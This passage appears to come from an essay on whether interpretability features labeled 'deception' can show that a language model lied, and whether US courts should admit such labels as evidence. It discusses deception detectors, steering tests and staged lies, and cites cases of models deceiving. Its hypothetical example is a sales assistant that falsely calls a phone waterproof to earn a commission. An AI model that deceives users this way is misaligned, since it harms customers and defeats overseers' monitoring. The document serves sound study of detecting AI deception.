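This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these features, but a capable model given ten attempts might find counterexamples for nearly any feature. The main experiments don't run the same test on a feature with an undisputed label, such as one for a famous bridge, so it is unclear how often a correct label would fail. Ma and colleagues also caution that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that a feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning behind it.

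The procedure would transfer to deception with few changes. An investigator could insert "trick" and "mislead" into honest answers and see whether the feature fires. A language model could write honest refusals, plot summaries and fraud warnings intended to produce false positives. It could also reword known lies from the model under investigation to see whether the feature stops firing. As a control, the investigator should run the same tests on a feature known to be good.

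### Steering, with controls

Even a feature that passed all these tests might only accompany lies. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that for a broad class of models, no amount of data on when a feature fires can in general settle what changing it would do. Let $H$ be the activations, $F(H)$ the output of interest (here, say, the log-probability of the false answer), and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes. For small changes, the average effect is

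$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\nabla F$ records how sensitive the output is to each part of the activations. Ordinary text reveals $F$ only along the directions in which activations actually vary. Steering usually pushes them partly in some other direction, where a different $F$ could fit all the same observations and give a different effect, even one of the opposite sign.

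In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd by association raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards as an illustration, but their broader tests agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when removing a feature had an effect, predictions from the model's own sensitivities got the direction right in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with only 17 to 35% for predictions from the features' association with the output. Calculating the sensitivities takes little compute but requires access to the model's weights.

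To test a deception feature, the investigator should use questions that the unsteered model answers truthfully when it has no reason to lie and falsely when it has one. If the label is right, turning the feature down should make the false answers rarer. The investigator should then repeat the experiment with random features, changed by the same amount. With 20 random features, the deception feature would have to reduce false answers more than every one of them to reach a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Secret Agenda steered Llama and mostly failed to stop the lying, but it had no counts or controls of this kind.

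A steering test needs more than random controls. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a model still worked when they suppressed any one of three features. When they suppressed all three together, it answered unrelated tasks with placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the activations equally didn't cause this in any of the three models they tested. Steering a set of deception features could likewise have a larger effect than the random controls only because it breaks the model, so the test should also include unrelated questions and several steering strengths.

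If removing a feature doesn't change the output, that result is also hard to interpret. Munigety's test sentences had the form "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each name, the SAE had a feature that fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in raw scores, by an average of 0.67 from a baseline of about 3.8. But with fifteen of these features removed at once, the model was still right on 98.4% of prompts. It evidently had other ways to get the answer, and a model that lies may likewise have other ways to produce the lie.

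Munigety then reworded the sentences. The features fired nearly as strongly as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and the effect for the name "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The features still separated the test cases perfectly when used as monitors. A steering result from one kind of prompt therefore may not hold for the disputed prompt, even when the feature fires on both. The features that distinguished most sharply between names also tended to have the smallest effects, but the correlation of -0.56 could be chance because there were only ten features. These results come from a small model and a simple task with a known answer, and they demonstrate the method more than they provide evidence about lying.

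### Training a second SAE

An SAE starts training from random numbers, so a different random seed can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features of one SAE with those of the other and counted a feature as shared if its direction and its match's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a small Pythia model and an SAE a quarter of the size, the figure was 42%. When they trained nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

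A good explanation score doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. Features that reappeared more widely had higher scores on average, but a substantial share of those found in only one SAE also scored well. One such feature, described as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865, but its nearest match in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

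*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature found in one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. The two studies probably differ mostly because they used different models and SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger ones. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features fired less often, mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and contributed little to the model's predictions.

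When an unstable feature did not reappear in another SAE, that SAE usually still captured the same information. As a group, the unstable features in one SAE covered much the same region of the activations as those in another, but each SAE divided it differently. If a deception feature has no counterpart in a second SAE, an investigator should therefore check whether several features there together represent the same information. If they do, the label applies to the group, and any one of them firing is weaker evidence of deception.

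To repeat the test on a second SAE, the investigator should find the direction closest to the original feature's and run the same counts on it. Searching the new labels for "deception" would let the investigator choose again which feature to test, which the plan was meant to prevent. The two SAEs should also be trained from different random seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the source of many public deception labels, started from the same seed, so agreement between SAEs in that collection is weaker evidence than it seems.

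A feature that reappears across training runs isn't an accident of one run, but its label can still be wrong. The stable features in GPT-2 included many for single words, so a feature for the word "lie" would probably reappear every time, even if it were mislabeled as a deception feature.

### Reporting the silent features

If an SAE has several features labeled "deception" and one fires, the others' silence is evidence too. In the invented example, a firing multiplies the odds of a lie over an honest error by 4, and silence multiplies them by 40/85, or 0.47. Suppose that three features each have these rates and make their mistakes independently. If one fires and two stay silent, the odds change by

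$$4 \times 0.47 \times 0.47 \approx 0.89$$

which slightly favors an honest error. A report that mentioned only the feature that fired would claim 4 to 1 in favor of a lie.

Of the 100 features that each fire on 2% of honest outputs, an average of two would fire on an honest answer. Three or more would fire on about a third of honest answers, and six or more on less than 5%. In practice, features with similar labels often fire together, so the investigator should count how many fire on real honest outputs instead of relying on this arithmetic.

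### Whether staged lies are good enough

All these tests need examples of known lies, which researchers usually have to stage. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the necessary examples. They describe three ways a staged lie can fail to be an actual lie.

- The model may be playing a part. In one test, the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and racing pulse, like a novelist. When the researchers asked who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
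- The behavior may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have no idea what its owner believes. Similarly, training can make a model give wrong answers whenever a certain name appears, without any aim of misleading anyone.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this even under questioning. Smith and colleagues think it is better to describe this as a changed belief than as a lie.

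The last problem also affects the method that adds a hint to an exam question, because the hint may persuade the model that its first answer was wrong. Taking labels from the model's visible reasoning helps, but only with lies that the model explicitly describes there. So a feature that fires on 60 of 100 staged lies might fire on 90% of real lies or on none of them.

An investigator can still measure the feature's false-alarm rates without staged lies, by collecting truthful text about deception and honest errors from the disputed model's ordinary work and counting how often the feature fires on each. Because the feature can fire on at most 100% of real lies, these rates limit how strongly a firing can favor a lie. In the invented example, the limit is 100 to 40, or 2.5 to 1, over truthful talk of deception, and 6.7 to 1 over an honest error. An investigator can therefore reject a feature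 with too many false alarms even if every staged lie was unconvincing.

The reply works only in that direction. To show that a firing supports an accusation, an investigator still needs lies like the disputed one. The investigator may get the closest available examples by rerunning the disputed conversation with one condition changed at a time, much as the NLA researchers did for test awareness. If the assistant calls the phone waterproof only when it earns a commission, and stops when the customer can see the product sheet, role-play, reflex and mistaken belief all become less likely explanations. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of test for telling a strategy from a reflex. The test also produces lies and honest answers in nearly the same words, and the investigator can count the feature's firings again on these.

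## Feature labels under the rules of evidence

Suppose the customer sues the shop whose sales assistant called the phone waterproof. The shop replies that the assistant misread the product sheet. The customer's lawyer obtains the assistant's activations and offers a United States federal court a printout showing that a feature labeled "deception" fired while the assistant wrote its answer. The judge must decide whether the jury may see the printout.

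The printout is relevant under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Whether anything inside a model could count as the shop's knowledge or intent is a separate legal question. Even if it could, the printout would still have to pass a much stricter test of reliability.

### The reliability test for experts

Rule 702 covers expert testimony. A qualified expert may give an opinion if the party offering it shows the judge that, more likely than not:

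- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The words "more likely than not" date from 2023. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh. A judge who doubts a label's reliability therefore shouldn't admit it and rely on the jury to discount it.

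In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five things a judge may consider about an expert's method: whether it can be tested and has been, its error rate, the standards that control its use, peer review, and general acceptance among specialists. The list is flexible, and a method can pass without satisfying every item.

### A number and a word

The customer's printout combines the outputs of two machines. The SAE measured how strongly the feature was active at each token. A labeling model generated the label "deception", perhaps months earlier, from passages unrelated to phones.

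The strength comes from a fixed calculation. An expert can confirm which version of the assistant, text, layer and SAE were used, then repeat the calculation. The shop's expert should get the same number, apart from small differences between computers. Mistakes are possible, for instance if the shop has updated the assistant since the sale, but the other side's expert can look for them in the usual way.

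The label is an inference about what the number means, and even a perfect record of the number does not support that inference. Similarly, in forensic chemistry, an instrument draws a chart with peaks and an analyst identifies the substance. Here the labeling model did the analyst's job, so the customer has to show separately that the label is reliable. Neither machine made the further inference from "this feature represents deception" to "the assistant was deceiving."

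### The *Daubert* factors applied to a label

A label can be tested because it implies where the feature should and shouldn't fire. The customer wants to use the label to show that the assistant lied, so the judge needs to know whether anyone has tested if the feature separates this assistant's lies from its honest mistakes. Most published tests don't attempt that. The shop's lawyer would probably cite Secret Agenda, where most of the deception features that DeLeeuw and colleagues monitored were inactive during most of the lies.

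An explanation score, such as a fuzzing score of 0.85, measures how well a scoring model recognized passages of web text. The error rate that matters to the shop is how often the feature fires on honest sales advice. Neither DeLeeuw and colleagues nor Anthropic reported such a rate for the deception features they watched. The customer's expert could measure it with the checks already described, but judges tend to be warier of research done only for a lawsuit, which is a further reason to fix the test plan in advance.

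Standards for producing labels barely exist. Pipelines choose their passages differently, and one labeling model can describe a feature as tracking the word "lying" while another describes the same feature as tracking dishonesty in general. A court has no standard for choosing between them, and a lawyer would naturally offer the more damaging label.

Peer review helps the customer even less. Reviewers can examine a labeling method, but not the millions of labels it produces, and developers publish system cards without outside review. Some reviewed work, such as Ma and colleagues' case against supposed reasoning features, would help the shop.

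The remaining factor is general acceptance. Many interpretability researchers use labels to explore a model, but that is different from accepting a feature's firing as a sign of lying, which Templeton and colleagues warned against in 2024. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that anyone yet has the examples needed to evaluate a deception detector.

A judge would have good grounds to exclude a label offered by itself. The recorded strength of the feature's activation would be much easier to admit, but the jury could not infer anything about deception from it without some account of what the feature responds to.

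### Relying on a label without proving it

The customer might instead call an expert who used the label in their analysis. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on inadmissible facts or data if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. An interpretability researcher would reasonably use labels to decide which of 16,000 features to examine. Concluding from one unchecked label that a model lied would be much less reasonable. The expert could therefore explain that a label led them to the feature, and then describe the tests that followed.

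Rule 703 also lets the expert disclose inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. An exhibit that labels a feature "deception" comes close to stating the accusation, so a judge could tell the expert to refer to the feature by its index number and describe the passages on which it fires.

A party challenging a feature label would want to see how it was produced. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Connecticut case, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over the prompts its expert had given an AI tool. The judge treated the prompts as part of the expert's method. The order is on hold until the district judge reviews it. If the reasoning holds up, an expert who had a model label features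 would probably have to produce the labeling prompt, the passages the model was given and any labels the expert discarded.

### Why a label is generally not hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. A machine-generated label generally isn't hearsay, even though the customer offers it to prove that the feature represents deception, because Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion. Furman adds a practical reason, which is that the law's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could ask the labeling model why it wrote "deception" instead of "card tricks", but its reply would be newly generated text, which might not describe how the model had chosen the label.

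In "Machine Testimony" (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a machine's design, ambiguous output or faulty analysis can mislead a jury, and that rules written for human witnesses do little to expose these faults. She suggested safeguards including disclosure before trial, access to the machine for testing, and the use of its inconsistent outputs to challenge it. These safeguards would suit feature labels well. For example, the shop's expert could run the labeling prompt ten times on different samples of passages. If the label came out as "deception" four times and "negotiation" six times, the jury could hear about all ten results.

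At least one legal scholar still sees a role for hearsay law. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) includes the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School. The article's title refers to a "hearsay solution" to the problem of AI evidence.

Some labels are written by people, and the ordinary hearsay rule applies to them. A court might have to find out who wrote the label at issue, because some published lists, such as Templeton and colleagues', don't include that information.

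The Constitution sets a further limit in criminal trials. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), as Furman summarizes it, the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not disclose an absent analyst's "testimonial" statements to the jury as the basis for an opinion. Lower courts disagree on whether an expert may rely on such statements without disclosing them, though most have so far held that the expert may not. A label that a researcher wrote years earlier for a public directory is unlikely to be testimonial, but an absent analyst's report for the prosecution on which features fired could well be.

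If someone sued Anthropic over a model's conduct, the plaintiff could offer the passage in Anthropic's own Mythos Preview card that says early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. The jury might then hear a conclusion drawn partly from feature labels before anyone had tested the labels in court. Anthropic would presumably respond with the more cautious analyses in the same card.

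### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to AI output that a testifying expert uses, but it doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of a witness who presses a button and reports a facial-recognition match. Bellin's example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, which no rule directly prevents. A technician could similarly read the label "deception" off a dashboard without knowing where it came from. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need technical knowledge, but the technician could claim to be reporting only what was on the screen.

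The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 when given by a witness (National Law Review, *AI Forensic Tools*, 2026). A court could admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

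The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. The objections pointed in different directions:

- **The rule was unnecessary.** The Department of Justice argued in a 13-page letter that existing rules already covered the evidence that mattered, and it predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A witness at the January 15 hearing thought it improbable that parties would offer such evidence without an expert.
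- **It was too broad.** The American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, feared that it would make location data and surveillance footage harder to admit, as National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. Others worried that parties with little money could not afford the necessary experts.
- **It would backfire.** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, argued that the text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable machine evidence.

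Responding to the fear that the rule would make it easier to admit AI evidence without an expert, Roth wrote that "the status quo already allows this." She also proposed replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". This would improve the rule for feature labels by separating the label, which is a conclusion, from the strength, which is closer to a measurement. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also wanted action, and said that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

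On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to advance the rule. It rewrote the draft and scheduled a discussion of it with technical and legal experts for the fall. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

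The experts met the committee in Boston on October 15. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. They also discussed a separate draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which matters little for labels because it concerns forged evidence. By early November, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

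### What Rule 707 would have meant for labels

The revised rule would have changed the outcome mainly in cases without an expert.

| How someone uses the label | Existing rules | Revised Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion rests partly on it | Rule 702 applies | No change |
| A technician reads it from a dashboard | Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply | The same reliability test as for an expert, with advance notice |
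| A party files a certified printout | The certificate covers authenticity, not reliability | The same reliability test as for an expert, with advance notice |
| An investigator uses it to choose transcripts | No trial rule applies | No change |

Even so, the draft might not have covered some labels. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". That definition probably covers a language model whatever it is writing, though a lawyer could argue that a label is none of these. The recorded strength is a harder case, and resembles the output of the ordinary software that troubled the panelists in Boston.

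The committee's explanatory note may remain useful even if the rule does not last, because a judge applying Rule 702 could ask the same questions. In the note, the committee tells courts to consider whether a system's data suit the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. A label made from novels and web pages would do badly on both counts in a dispute about customer service. Under the note, courts should also consider what records the system keeps. Neuronpedia, for instance, had not kept all the records that Chen needed to check its scores.

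Another question in the note is whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system. They have access to Gemma's features, but outsiders can't run Claude's. According to National Law Review, the same conflict over access is likely with other forensic tools, whose makers don't want to reveal their error rates or training data. A developer that wanted to use its own features in its defense would probably have to let the other side test them.

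The note advises judges to exclude a result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but it allows validation studies that show a low error rate to make up for the missing explanation. This seems right for labels, because nobody needs to know why Llama or Claude produced a particular word if tests show that the word fits.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", but authentication requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. A court might take a high explanation score as proof of accuracy and inquire no further. The committee's note would have prevented this by stating that evidence which passes Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but not the other way round. Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, has called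 for the provision's abolition. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, published in *Texas Law Review*, studies the court opinions that apply it. Abolition would remove a phrase that courts can mistake for a reliability test, but without Rule 707 it wouldn't supply an actual test.

### The English presumption

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had worked. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the presumption later helped the Post Office convict subpostmasters using faulty data from its Horizon accounting system. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the law. The presumption would support a feature's recorded activation strength but should do little to support its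 label, because a labeling model can work exactly as its makers intended and still write the wrong label. A UK judge has also told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

### A lead, support or proof

How reliable a label has to be depends on its use. An investigator can use even an unreliable label as a lead. If a feature flags 1,000 out of a million transcripts and 50 of those contain a lie, 95% of the flags are wrong, but the investigator has far fewer transcripts to read. Anthropic uses its features in roughly this way. The main danger is that the investigator treats the unflagged transcripts as honest. Federal agencies generally don't apply the Federal Rules of Evidence in their own hearings, so a regulator has more freedom than a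 court to start from a weak signal.

A firing has to meet further conditions before it can support other evidence. Suppose the customer also has messages showing that the shop paid the assistant's developer a commission on each sale, and a transcript in which the assistant told an engineer the truth. The firing strengthens this evidence only to the extent that the feature fires more often on lies than on honest errors in similar conversations. It must also give the jury information they don't already have. If the feature fires because the customer mentioned a scam, the jury can already read that in the customer's conversation and would be counting it twice.

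Proof by itself is the most demanding use. The odds of a lie after a firing are

$$\frac{P(\text{lie}\mid\text{fires})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{fires})} = \frac{P(\text{fires}\mid\text{lie})}{P(\text{fires}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

If the assistant lies in one answer out of a thousand, the odds that a given answer is a lie are 1 to 999 before the feature's firing is considered. For the firing to make a lie more likely than not, the usual civil standard, the feature would have to be more than 999 times as likely to fire on a lie as on an honest answer. Even a feature that fired on every lie would meet that standard only if it fired on less than about 0.1% of honest answers.

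Criminal courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but for a 95% probability of deception, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 19,000. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms were rare enough to give that ratio, an expert would need about 57,000 honest answers on which the feature never fired, far more than in any published test of a deception label.

### Whether a court should admit one

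The customer's argument for admission would be strongest if the expert had chosen one feature in advance, counted how often it fired on the assistant's known lies and honest errors, steered the assistant with it using random features as controls, and given the shop everything needed to repeat the work. Rule 702 doesn't require certainty. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court wrote that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Excluding the expert would also deprive the jury of information about the assistant that no witness could give from memory.

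The shop would answer that the expert's known lies were staged. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The gap between a lie told on instruction in a laboratory and a false answer to a customer may be too great. The shop could also cite Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors who hear that an automated system found "deception" inside a language model may give that word far more weight than the measurements behind it.

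On the published evidence, the shop should win if the customer offers only the label, whether through a printout, a technician or an expert who merely repeats it. If the customer offers a feature that has been tested, the decision should depend on how closely the lies used in the test resemble the disputed answer. The customer would have a much better chance if the test used variations on the disputed conversation rather than lies from a party game. The expert could then report how often the feature fired in each variation without telling the jury about its "deception" label.
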